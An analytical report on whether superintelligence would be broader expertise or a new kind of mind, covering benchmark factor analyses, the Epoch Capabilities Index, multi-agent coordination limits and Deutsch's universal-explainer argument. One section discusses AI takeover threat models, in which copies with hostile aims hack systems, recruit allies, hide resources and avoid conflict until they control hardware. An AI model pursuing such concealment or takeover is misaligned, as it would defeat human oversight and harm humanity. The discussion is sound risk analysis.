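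Goldfeder and colleagues also doubt that one system should do everything, and say that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry. They argue that, with finite resources, a specialist will usually beat a generalist at the specialist's own task. They support this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no learning method is best for every problem. The theorem concerns an average in which all problems count equally, so it has little force against a measure like Υ, which gives simple problems more weight. The argument from finite resources is stronger, but it barely weakens the broad-expert account, because many specialists can be combined into one broad system. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves describe models that send each question to a specialised part of the network, and a patient with Alzheimer's would not care whether the cure came from one generalist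 or from a hundred specialists sharing an interface.

### What benchmark scores have in common

Someone who accepts all of these objections can still say that rough rankings are useful. The choice of weights hardly matters if systems that are good at one thing tend to be good at everything else, and researchers can check whether they do.

They do this with factor analysis or the closely related principal component analysis. They start with a table that has a row for each AI model and a column for each benchmark, a standard test with a numerical score. They put the columns on a common scale, then find the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between models. If every pair of *n* benchmarks has a correlation of *r*, the best weighted sum captures a share (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n* of the total variation. For 12 benchmarks with a correlation of 0.79, that is 81%.

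The figures for current models are roughly the same. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed a public leaderboard as of July 2026, using 96 model configurations (models at particular settings, such as high or low reasoning effort) with scores on all 12 benchmarks. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and one component captured 79% of the total variation. In a stricter analysis, which counts only the variation that the benchmarks share, the first of three factors accounted for 74.5%.

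Zhu also ran a more practical test, in which he hid one of the four benchmarks that stand in for paid professional work and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of the other scores accounted for about 77% of the differences between models, and a prediction from three factors raised this to 81%. The improvement was statistically reliable with simple linear methods but reversed with another family of methods, which fitted the data worse. A single number is therefore a good guide to which of two models will probably do better at an office task, and extra dimensions help only a little.

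Other studies mostly agree that one factor dominates. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put its share at 66% across 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% across 156 models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90% on five well-known benchmarks, though with only 19 models.

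Some studies are exceptions and find several factors. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three, which explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance and which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, retained five. The *ADELE technical blog*, which describes a rival method of evaluation, attributes such disagreements to changes in which AI systems are available to test and to benchmarks that cover too few mental abilities.

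Researchers agree less about what the second factor is. In Krakauer's data, it accounts for 7% of the variation and separates school arithmetic and short programming exercises from competition mathematics and graduate-level science. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, describes a second component of borderline significance. Models that score high on it tend to be good at agentic tasks (long jobs that a system carries out by itself) but bad at vision and mathematics. "Claudiness" refers to Anthropic's Claude models. The two analyses used different tests and models, so their second factors may reflect different priorities among developers rather than a deep division in machine intelligence.

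### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI publishes a scale based on the common factor, called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives the reason for using one scale, which is that benchmark scores are correlated even across categories. The median correlation is 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, compared with 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category.

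The index gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The model's expected score on the benchmark follows an S-shaped curve,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope were 0.1, a model 10 points more capable should score 73%, and one 20 points more capable should score 88%. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the known scores. This is circular, because a model counts as capable if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as hard if capable models do badly on it. The circularity is harmless, and estimating everything together lets Epoch compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, provided that other models' scores link the benchmarks they were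 tested on.

The units of Epoch AI's scale are arbitrary. Its *Methodology* assigns 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, and all other scores are set relative to those two. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that a single score means nothing, but that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a forum post, replies that only the modelling assumptions make those steps equal, as with IQ scores. This objection has little effect on the order of the models, but it does affect claims that progress is speeding up, because those claims depend on the size of the steps.

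Putting humans on the same scale is harder. Another post, *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, tries this but calls a single axis for humans and AI "arguably quite objectionable". Some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, so no single difficulty *D* can be right for both. The post therefore also tries four axes of skill.

### Why the common factor need not be g

Human test scores also rise and fall together. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman attributed this to a general intelligence he called *g*. The main component of human test scores typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation. The similarity does not necessarily mean that AI models have *g* too, or more of it than humans.

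But a common factor is a statistical summary that very different causes can produce. Krakauer distinguishes *g* as a pattern in test scores from *g* as a single mental capacity that causes the pattern. Whether that capacity exists is controversial even for humans. Some psychologists think test scores correlate because each test draws on a sample of many small processes, and any two samples overlap.

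There are further explanations for a common factor in AI models' scores. Developers build each model to improve on the last, train it on much the same text as their competitors use, and aim at the same well-known benchmarks. If psychologists tested children from five to eighteen as one group, nearly all the tests would correlate strongly because older children do better at everything. Release dates have a similar effect on models. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the main factor. After he removed the trend over time, the factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the sample was too small to rule out the possibility that it hadn't fallen. Krakauer's fell from 90% to 77%. The remaining common factor is still strong, but it may reflect a model's size or its developer's budget. Ilić and Gignac ask in their title whether their factor shows general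 intelligence or "achievement". By Krakauer's account they favour achievement, which is closer to acquired knowledge than to the ability to reason about something new.

More fundamentally, these studies cannot show how AI compares with humans because they measure differences between models, and a weakness that all models share produces no differences. Imagine three models that score (60, 50, 10), (75, 65, 15) and (90, 80, 20) in mathematics, biology and law. One factor explains all of the variation between them, and any sensible index will rank them correctly. But a lawyer who scores (50, 50, 95) is worse than the best model in two subjects and vastly better in the third. A strong common factor among models therefore supports rough rankings of one AI against another much more than rankings of AI against people, and it is compatible with everything Chilson and Schwitzgebel say about strange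 intelligence.

### Jagged ability

People call an AI's abilities jagged when they are superhuman on some tasks and below human on others, including tasks that look similar. Current systems have jagged abilities. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, is weak at software engineering, even though it ranked first in Kan and colleagues' comparison. In early 2026, Chilson and Schwitzgebel listed manual dexterity and reliably interpreting everyday visual scenes among the things that people do easily and AI systems struggle with.

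One way to deal with jaggedness is to require a whole set of abilities, not just a good average. Hendrycks and colleagues do this in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which requires an AGI to match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". As Krakauer explains, they build on a theory of human intelligence that has *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and stored knowledge below it, and narrow skills at the bottom. Read strictly, their definition would exclude a system with excellent knowledge but no ability to reason about new problems, however high its average. Goldfeder and colleagues object that the definition is needlessly narrow because it takes its list of abilities from humans. That would be a serious fault in a definition of superintelligence, since the list might omit the abilities that humans lack, but a human list seems about right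 for judging when AI can replace a human professional.

Jaggedness is a problem for the broad-expert account. If an AI designs excellent drugs for Alzheimer's but misreads slides of brain tissue, the institute still needs its pathologists, and the work goes no faster than they do. Defenders can answer that developers will have filled such gaps by the time AI is advanced, and they may be right, but the gaps will probably not all close at once. Genewein and colleagues expect even the first AGI, which would match only an ordinary person on most tasks, to be superhuman on many others. Similarly, an AI that has just reached expert level in its weakest field will probably be far beyond the experts in its strongest, so "about as good as the best humans in nearly every field" would describe its weakest fields.

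Uneven results are less of a problem for the view that advanced AI would be qualitatively smarter than humans. That view requires only that an AI can solve one important kind of problem that humans never could, and the AI may still be very bad at law. Such an ability could even be missed in an overall score, since improvement on one benchmark out of twelve barely changes the average.

But odd failures are still evidence about how a system gets its good results. An AI that solves a difficult problem but fails at an easier version of it may have a concept that is foreign to us and doesn't cover the easier case, or it may have memorised something close to the difficult solution. The blind spots that amateurs can exploit in superhuman Go programs raise the same question. Explaining every such failure as strange intelligence makes the qualitative account impossible to refute. That explanation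 is more convincing when the failures form a consistent pattern, as they did with the image programs, and when the system keeps solving hard problems that were not in its training data.

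## What breadth, speed and copying add to expert ability

Suppose developers fill the gaps in an AI's abilities, so that it works at expert level even in its weakest field, but no copy of it ever has a thought that a human expert could not have. On the broad-expert account, its breadth, speed and number of copies would still let it outdo every institution on Earth.

### A country of geniuses

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) describes an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do anything a person can do through a computer, including directing laboratory experiments. It works on tasks by itself for days or weeks, asking for clarification when it needs to, as a good employee would. The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies can work separately or collaborate as people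 do, perhaps with some groups trained further in particular specialities.

Amodei defines these geniuses as somewhat better than the best humans, which is a little beyond expert level. But he still measures their work by how long humans would take to do it, predicting that they would make in five to ten years the progress that human biologists would have made in 50 to 100. The comparison makes sense only if the AI mostly makes discoveries that humans would eventually have made without it.

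In January 2026, Amodei repeated his definition of a country of geniuses in *The Adolescence of Technology*, imagining a population of 50 million that could take ten cognitive actions for each of ours. Later that year, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that one or two more years of the current trend would probably produce such a country. He also expects AI to help build better AI, so he does not present the geniuses as the end of the process. Some readers complain that the image therefore describes a brief stage, since whatever makes 50 million geniuses possible may soon allow far more minds, and far smarter ones.

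Aguirre points out that no human is an expert in everything, so an AI that was a broad expert would already exceed any one person in breadth. *Keep the Future Human* asks readers to picture the ten most capable people they know of, combined into one person who speaks 100 languages, never tires and works for less than the minimum wage. This person would have an advantage over a committee of the same ten people, because committee members often don't know that a colleague has the fact they need.

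In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined the same breadth spread across "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a limited job, including developing new services. Genewein and colleagues cite him for the idea that such a collection could grow out of an ordinary market for AI tools. His proposal is about how developers would organise advanced AI. It sets no limit on how able each service could be, and it allows for services that are far better than any human at their own jobs.

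In a blunter version of the broad-expert account, the "super" in superintelligence refers only to faster processing, larger memories and instant copying. People who predict minds of a different kind usually point to these advantages, but on this view they only let a system perform familiar mental operations on a larger scale, just as a crane lifts more than a person can but is still only lifting. This is a good reply to anyone who treats speed as proof of a new kind of thought, but it does not show that more of the same never produces a new ability. To show that, supporters rely on a supposedly complete list of the ways in which any system can deal with missing information and conflicting demands. They say that nobody can describe another way, but we would probably find it hard to describe an ability that humans lacked.

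### The advantages of digital minds

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, which are more useful to consider one at a time. The table's last column is this report's own judgment about their list.

| Advantage | What it allows | Effect on expert ability |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Reading several books in seconds | Multiplies it |
| Processing speed | Longer chains of thought, or more of them at once, in the same time | Multiplies it |
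| Memory | Keeping far more material in view, and memorising much of the internet | May change its kind |
| Moving between machines | Switching to better hardware, or spreading over many computers | Multiplies it |
| Exact copying | Starting new copies of an expert, with all its memories, and stopping them when demand falls | Multiplies it |
| Shared experience | Giving every copy what each copy has learned | May change its kind |

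Exact copying is probably the most valuable of the advantages that only multiply ability. A country that wants another thousand neurologists has to train each of them for more than a decade, but an AI developer only has to train one model and copy it.

A much larger working memory might do more than multiply ability, because, as Bostrom suggested, it might let a mind see patterns that people miss. Shared experience might also do more, because copies of one network can pool the changes that training makes to their weights. If 10,000 copies each worked for a year in a different memory clinic, every copy could end up with 10,000 years of clinical experience. Human doctors pool their experience too, but through case notes and papers, which leave out whatever the writer didn't notice or think worth recording. A sign of early Alzheimer's too faint for any one doctor to notice would never get into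 the notes.

An AI can learn only so much from pooled records, however. Genewein and colleagues warn that watching someone else's decisions may not be enough to learn how to make them. For example, if doctors give a drug mainly to patients who look strong, and the records don't mention how the patients looked, the drug will seem to work better than it does.

The number of AI copies that can run depends on effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly growth of about 1.5 times in hardware performance per dollar, 2.5 times in hardware spending and 3 times in algorithmic efficiency to get 11.25, which they round down to 10. Ten more years at that rate would allow 10 billion copies for every one that can run today. Even if spending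 stopped growing, they expect the computing cost of a fixed AI workload to fall at least fourfold each year. At a fourfold rate, a job that costs $1 billion now would cost about $15,000 in eight years.

This supports the broad-expert account without assuming further breakthroughs, because today's abilities would become cheap even if the best systems stopped improving. But the estimate is rough, and the best AI may need much more computation per copy than today's systems.

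### Discovery by combining fields

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, combined findings from two sets of papers that hardly ever cited each other and proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, in which cold or stress cuts off blood to the fingers and toes. One set reported that patients tend to have thick blood, platelets that clump and blood vessels that narrow too readily. The other reported that fish oil makes blood thinner, reduces clumping and relaxes blood vessels. A small controlled trial published in 1989 found that fish oil delayed attacks in the cold for patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, but not for the others.

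Swanson combined two facts that had already been published, which required no new concept or experiment. Any specialist could follow the reasoning once they saw it.

There may be many links of this kind. If medicine has 1,000 specialities, there are 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. A researcher who masters two specialities covers one pair, while a system that has mastered all of them covers every pair and every group of three. The system still has to look for the links, because it can have two facts in memory without noticing that they fit together. But a million copies could give each pair some attention within hours. Most of the links they found would be coincidences or dead ends, so testing would be the slow part. Breadth helps with testing only to the extent that it helps the AI guess which links are worth a trial.

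Amodei relies on the same idea when he argues that hundreds of such discoveries are waiting in biology. His example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system. He says that biologists had known of it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could be used to edit genes. The example is weaker than it looks, because biologists in the 1980s had found only a set of odd repeats in bacterial DNA, and experiments did not show that these belonged to an immune system until 2007. Someone who had read every paper in 1990 would not have had the facts needed to make the connection.

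Amodei also estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or intervene in living things, accounts for over half of the progress in biology. He thinks many more talented researchers could raise that rate at least tenfold, and notes that the same few people often make these discoveries, often on small budgets. This is evidence that talent matters, but it fits the qualitative account at least as well. If a few scientists make most of the breakthroughs, a million competent specialists might contribute less than a single mind better than those few.

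AI systems have begun to do what Swanson did. Genewein and colleagues, citing work by Gottweis and colleagues, mention "hypothesis tournaments" that look for new uses for existing drugs. In Google's version, an "AI co-scientist" announced in 2025, several AI agents propose ideas from the literature, criticise them and rank them by comparing them in pairs. Google's researchers reported that some of the drugs it suggested for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. Human specialists helped choose which suggestions to test, and many compounds that kill cancer cells in a dish fail in patients. The result is modest so far, and it is the kind that the broad-expert account predicts.

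### How broad current expertise is

The best-known test of expert knowledge across fields is Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in early 2025. Its 2,500 questions cover over 100 subjects, from classics to organic chemistry, and specialists wrote them to be hard even for other specialists. The best models at first scored below 10%. By February 2026 Google was reporting about 44% for Gemini 3.1 Pro without tools, and considerably stronger models have come out since. Probably no person could come close to 44% on the whole exam, although a specialist may well beat the model in their own subject.

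The rise exaggerates how fast the models improved. The exam's makers kept only questions that leading models of the time got wrong, so the first scores were bound to be low. The answer key also contains errors. In 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit research lab, estimated that published research contradicts the official answers to about 29% of the text-only questions in chemistry and biology. And every question has a short answer that somebody already knows, while much of an expert's work is deciding what to ask.

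Long practical jobs are better evidence of expert ability, though the most striking examples are in fields where a computer can check the result. Genewein and colleagues list a case in which AI translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and another in which it found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system and drafted fixes. Their list includes nothing from law, management or patient care.

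### How fast a million experts could work

The effect of speed and numbers on a large project depends on how much of it consists of work that people can divide. Let *W* be the years spent waiting for the outside world, *S* the years of thinking in which each step needs the one before, and *L* the remaining labour in expert-years. With *N* copies that run at *v* times human speed and cooperate perfectly, the project takes

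*T* = *W* + *S*/*v* + *L*/(*vN*).

A group of 30,000 experts, about the size of the one in DeepMind's definition of superintelligence, would put in 300,000 expert-years over ten years. A million copies of an expert-level AI running at ten times human speed would supply 10 million expert-years every year. If the work could be divided completely, they would finish it in 0.03 years, or about 11 days.

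If a fifth of the ten years is sequential thinking, those two years take the copies 73 days. The other four fifths of the labour takes nearly nine days, for a total of about 12 weeks. Using a hundred times as many copies would save only about nine days, whereas running the original million at 100 times human speed would cut the total to about eight days.

If that fifth is waiting for experiments, the project takes about two years, and running the copies faster or adding more of them can't shorten it further. The copies then miss DeepMind's standard, which requires the result in about a tenth of the time. Curing Alzheimer's is probably a project of this kind, and waiting may take up much more than a fifth of it.

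Amodei accepts that experiments take time, and he is very sceptical that AI could fit a century of biology into one year. He still expects a tenfold acceleration. For a single project, that would require the waiting to take less than a tenth of the project's original length. His two main reasons for expecting this speedup are that most discoveries in biology do not depend on one another, so the waits can overlap, and that AI could shorten the waits themselves. It could do so by developing better cell and animal models or by finding drugs that work so well that a short trial is enough. Covid vaccines based on mRNA, for example, won approval in nine months. He is optimistic about preventing Alzheimer's because he suspects that biologists mainly lack the tools to measure what is going wrong.

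The second reason is compatible with the qualitative account. Copies of a good expert would choose experiments about as well as a good expert does, and might need 20 rounds to find the cause of a disease, while a mind that learned more from each result might need four. When most of a project's time is spent waiting for results, better judgment shortens it more than another million copies would.

### Where more agents stop helping

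The formula assumes that the copies waste nothing on coordination, and experiments with groups of AI agents show that they waste a lot.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams of up to four in 260 configurations, giving both the same tools and total computation budget. On financial analysis, teams with a coordinator did 80.8% better than one agent, because one member could study company filings while others read the news or assessed a firm's operations. On a planning game in which players craft objects from materials, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object. The teams split this into separate jobs, such as checking an inventory that everyone could already see, and spent their budget on messages. Across all six benchmarks,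 using a team lowered performance by an average of 0.3%. Teams tended to do worse than a single agent that could already solve more than about 45% of the tasks.

This experiment fixed the total computation, whereas each of a million geniuses would bring its own. It therefore measures how much dividing work hurts performance better than it measures how much extra labour helps.

In other experiments that did add labour, output rose more slowly than the number of agents. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes agents that can help one another without any loss to themselves. When the group grew from 10 to 20 agents, competent models generally produced more in total, but each agent became less efficient. GPT-5-mini's efficiency, for instance, fell from 95.1% to 30.3%. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li and Gu (2026) had identical agents work on a task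 one after another and found diminishing returns, which they attribute mostly to the effort of coordinating.

The largest teams were in web development. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of 1 to 32 agents build the same applications and counted the tokens (fragments of words) they used. Tokens per agent fell until there were about eight agents and then rose. That is an odd measure of efficiency, because each agent in a larger team has less to do, and the total number of tokens rose throughout. The likely reason for the waste is that, as in human organisations, the number of pairs that might need to talk grows much faster than the team. Eight agents form 28 pairs, 32 form 496, and a million form about 500 billion. Companies use managers to deal with this, and Wu and colleagues propose a coordinator to do the same. It produced work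 of competitive quality for a similar number of tokens, but more slowly.

Exact copying also has a drawback of its own, which is that copies tend to make the same mistakes. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measure this with a formula from survey statistics. If the answers of *N* agents have an average correlation of ρ, they carry as much independent information as

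*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

separate agents would. With a correlation of 0.5, 30 agents are worth 1.9 independent ones, and a million are worth 2.0. In the experiments, 30 copies of a small model debated hard multiple-choice questions and gave hardly more variety of answers than one copy did. On arithmetic problems the effective number of agents levelled off at about 1.8 when the copies debated, but reached about 6 when each one merely reconsidered its own answer. Among the changes that Bertalanič and Fortuna tried, only mixing different models raised the ceiling.

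This reduces one benefit of having many copies, because many attempts at a problem are worth much less when they are not independent. A February 2026 article in The Conversation describes human intelligence as collective and dependent on a diversity of perspectives. By that standard, eight billion people with different lives have a diversity that a million copies of one network lack. The article goes too far when it claims that AI systems process information in isolation, since the agents in all these experiments exchange information. But it is right that comparing an AI with one person at a time unfairly favors the AI.

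Defenders of the broad-expert account reply that most of these experiments used small or older models on short tasks, where there was little work to divide. They also point out that developers can train copies in different specialities or combine models from different companies. Genewein and colleagues add that an AI chief executive could talk to every employee directly, which would remove many layers of management. They consider it an open question, however, whether groups of identical models can achieve more than the sum of their members.

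Even if coordination losses wasted 97% of the copies' labour, a million copies would still match 30,000 experts working at ten times human speed. They would finish the ten-year project in one year if it involved no waiting. Losses would have to be much worse than this before human institutions could keep up.

### Whether numbers alone could overpower humanity

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI could threaten all of humanity without being smarter than humans. Training a model takes vastly more computation than running it, so he estimates that whoever trains the first human-level AI could use the same hardware to run several hundred million copies for a year. If the copies shared an aim that conflicted with ours, they could earn money online, break into computer systems, recruit human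 allies and build up resources somewhere people could not easily reach. That many copies, unusually united, might defeat humanity even with ordinary human skills.

Amodei reaches a similar conclusion about his 50 million geniuses, who he thinks would have a "fairly good shot" at taking over the world if they chose to. Although they would have no bodies, he argues that they could take control of existing robots and design new ones. They might not even need robots, since people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met.

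A more serious objection is that the copies run in data centres that belong to someone else. Unlike fifty million human rebels, who could scatter and grow food, fifty million copies need those data centres, electricity and a supply of chips. All of these depend for now on human workers, and an operator who notices the plot can cut the power. Other AI systems might also help defend the humans. And if the copies make the same mistakes, a trick that exposes one of them may expose them all.

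Karnofsky answers that the copies would avoid open conflict until they had secured their own hardware. That could work, but a very large number of agents would have to keep a secret for a long time while humans study their behaviour. The objection is therefore strong while humans still run the power stations and chip factories, and weakens as humans hand that work to machines. An AI that was also qualitatively smarter than humans might need far fewer copies.

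## Whether some problems lie beyond human understanding

Even a million cooperating experts would make no progress on a problem that no human mind could understand. The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that no such problems exist. If he is right, an AI might think faster and remember more than we do, but we could come to understand every idea it had. The most interesting version of the claim that AI would be qualitatively smarter than humans would then be false.

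### The universal explainer

Deutsch calls humans "universal explainers" because he thinks they can explain anything that has an explanation. He makes the case in several places, and put together it runs roughly as follows:

1. All thinking is computation.
2. The human brain is a universal computer, so apart from limits of speed and memory it can run any program that any other computer can run.
3. Technology can remove those limits.
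4. Humans already have the ability to create explanations, and no higher ability of that kind exists.
5. So an AI could understand nothing that humans, with suitable aids, could not.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that a single machine could imitate every other computing machine, given a description of the other machine and enough time and memory. An old laptop with enough added storage can therefore run a supercomputer's programs, though very slowly. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, applies this idea of a universal computer to the brain to answer the worry that humans might be to AIs as insects are to humans. He writes that human brains "can think anything that AGIs can", subject only to limits of speed and memory, and that technology can make up the difference in both.

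Perhaps the brain has special equipment for, say, mathematical insight, and an AI could have equipment we lack. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch replies that any such equipment would be another part of the brain, exchanging electrical and chemical signals with the rest. He argues that an artificial device could compute the same signals, so a surgeon could implant one in a person born without the equipment.

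The astrophysicist Martin Rees has speculated that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a forum post, quotes Deutsch's reply from his book. Deutsch argues that if we lack only speed or memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If we lack something else, then Rees is claiming that part of the world cannot be explained, which Deutsch calls "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural".

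### From computing to understanding

The weak point is the step from computing to understanding, because someone can carry out a computation without understanding it, like the clerk who works out an AI's answer by hand. A commenter on the forum post says he could have learned to shuffle the symbols of Boolean logic in kindergarten, but he would not have known why he was doing it or been able to rediscover the rules once he forgot them.

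The Church-Turing Thesis holds that a universal computer can carry out any step-by-step procedure. It doesn't cover understanding, so it doesn't imply that humans are universal explainers. Some of Deutsch's admirers overlook this. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, for example, claims that our universality as explainers "falls out of the Church-Turing Thesis". In his book, Deutsch more carefully calls it a guess that every true AI would be a general-purpose explainer, and he concedes that there could conceivably be several levels of universality. He "tentatively" assumes otherwise because he knows of no plausible argument for separate levels.

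His comments to Patel about apes show how much depends on this assumption. He thinks an ape's brain could in principle run a human mind if somebody made intricate changes to its neurons. So by his account, the ape has good enough hardware and lacks only the program. But if good enough hardware doesn't let apes understand quantum theory, it doesn't guarantee that we can understand everything either. An AI might run a program as far beyond ours as ours is beyond the ape's.

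Deutsch could answer that a surgeon might install the AI's program in a human brain too. This would show that a human could *become* something that understands the AI, in the same sense that an ape could become something that understands quantum theory. But that is a claim about what Bostrom calls indirect reach, whereas the qualitative account concerns what humans could do with more time, people or knowledge, without rewiring their brains.

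So Deutsch's argument depends on the claim that no better program exists, which Patel challenged with two examples. A cat may jump onto a door handle to open the door without having seen another cat do it. This looks like a limited form of creativity, and if cats' creativity can be limited, ours might be too. Patel also cited a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults could not do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether these people could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch attributes the cat's behavior to sophisticated genetic knowledge that evolved for jumping on branches. He attributes the adults' difficulty to culture and motivation, and compares them to a friend who will never be motivated enough to learn Mandarin.

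Both replies could be true. But if every failure to understand can be attributed to a lack of interest or the wrong upbringing, no failure could count against the theory. Deutsch regards his view that all interesting problems are soluble as a philosophical theory, and accepts that no experiment could refute it.

Deutsch's argument about the burden of proof is stronger. He says that anyone who claims something is impossible must explain why, as logicians did when they proved that some mathematical questions are undecidable. He doesn't think it is enough to say that we would be arrogant to expect to know everything. This is a fair complaint about Rees, who only speculates. However, Deutsch also claims that something is impossible, namely a mind that can understand more than we can, and he has no proof of it. His dilemma leaves out the possibility that part of the world has a natural explanation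 that some minds can understand and ours cannot, just as humans can understand quantum theory and chimpanzees cannot.

### When speed and memory are enough to matter

Even if Deutsch is right that humans lack only speed and memory, the difference might be so large that calling it only a difference of degree would make no practical sense. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) writes that the gaps studied in complexity theory, the field concerned with how much time and memory problems require, are usually "so vast that one has to consider them qualitative gaps as well". He likens them to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

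Aaronson's main example is the search for mathematical proofs. A computer can find any proof that takes up to 1,000 binary symbols by checking every string of that length, but there are 2^1000 of them, or about 10^301. If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe had checked 10^20 strings per second since the Big Bang, they would have checked fewer than 10^118 in total.

An AI would fail at this search too, and limits that apply to every mind give it no advantage over humans. Extra speed also helps little here. Each additional symbol doubles the number of strings, so a machine that runs a million times faster than another can search only about 20 symbols further in the same time, because 2^20 is about a million. On a problem whose running time grows with the square of its size, the faster machine could handle cases 1,000 times larger. To do much better than humans at hard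 searches, an AI would need a better method, not just a faster processor. Humans could then use that method too, unless they couldn't understand it.

*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) predicts that people will be unable in practice to understand some of a superintelligence's explanations, even if they could with infinite time. It compares us to simple automata that cannot recognise patterns that more complex machines recognise easily. The comparison assumes that an explanation is about as complicated as the computation behind it, but good explanations are usually far simpler. A person can understand why a cold front brings rain without following the trillions of operations a computer performs to forecast the weather.

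Memory may be a bigger obstacle than speed, because it limits how much a person can consider at once. In 2005 the psychologist Graeme Halford and his colleagues asked 30 academics and graduate students, all used to reading such data, to interpret graphs in which several variables affected one another. Participants became slower and less accurate when the number of interacting variables rose from three to four, and with five they did no better than chance. If Alzheimer's depends on an interaction among 50 variables, no neurologist will ever be able to consider the whole interaction at once.

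Forming new concepts gives humans a good way around this limit. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) gives an example from a model of how children learn words. A child can build the concept *lift* from simpler ones, since to lift something is to cause it to go up. After that, *lift* takes up one place in a longer thought instead of three. Rule and Piantadosi think humans can probably express anything in principle, which is close to Deutsch's view, but that limited resources constrain us tightly in practice. Learning new concepts therefore makes a real difference to what people can think. The right concepts might likewise reduce our 50 variables to three.

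But this works only if people can learn the parts of an idea separately. It might not work for problems whose parts all depend on one another, where Bostrom expects a quality superintelligence to do best. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody really learns a new concept, but according to Rule and Piantadosi, he thought that people might *acquire* concepts without learning them when their working memory grows. If so, a larger working memory could give people concepts that they couldn't get from teaching.

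*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) argues that human intelligence is a response to constraints that machines need not share, such as having one brain of fixed capacity and being able to communicate very little of what is in it. An AI without these constraints might not need to break its ideas into small parts, but it might still be able to do so to help us understand them.

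Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks have a practical version of the same dispute. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) formulates a "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", the view that humans could understand everything a network does, given enough time, concise explanations and aids to memory. A weaker version applies only to most of what a network does. The alternative is that networks use "alien concepts", which play a part in the computation but which no human could comprehend. The weaker principle has an advantage over Deutsch's theory because researchers can measure how much of a network's behaviour their explanations account for. The part they can't explain may not involve alien concepts, since somebody may explain it later. Grandmasters have learned some new ideas from a chess program, which is mild support for the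 optimistic view.

### McGinn's cognitive closure

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn argues that some truths are permanently beyond human understanding. He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that theory. He presumes that monkeys are closed to the theory of electrons. Human minds are also biological products with their own biases and blind spots, and he writes that "total cognitive openness is not guaranteed for human beings".

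To show how this could happen, he imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives. It would notice that wood burns and salt dissolves, and it might wonder why. But it could never find out, because the explanation involves atoms, which it cannot see. The world would seem deeply mysterious to it only because of the limits of its own mind.

McGinn thinks humans cannot understand how the brain produces consciousness. He argues that some natural property of the brain must explain it, but that we cannot find this property through introspection or by studying the brain. Through introspection we find our experiences but not their dependence on the brain, and when we study the brain from outside we find cells and signals but no experience. He adds that a complete theory would have to let us grasp what bats experience when they find their way by echo, which he considers impossible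 for us.

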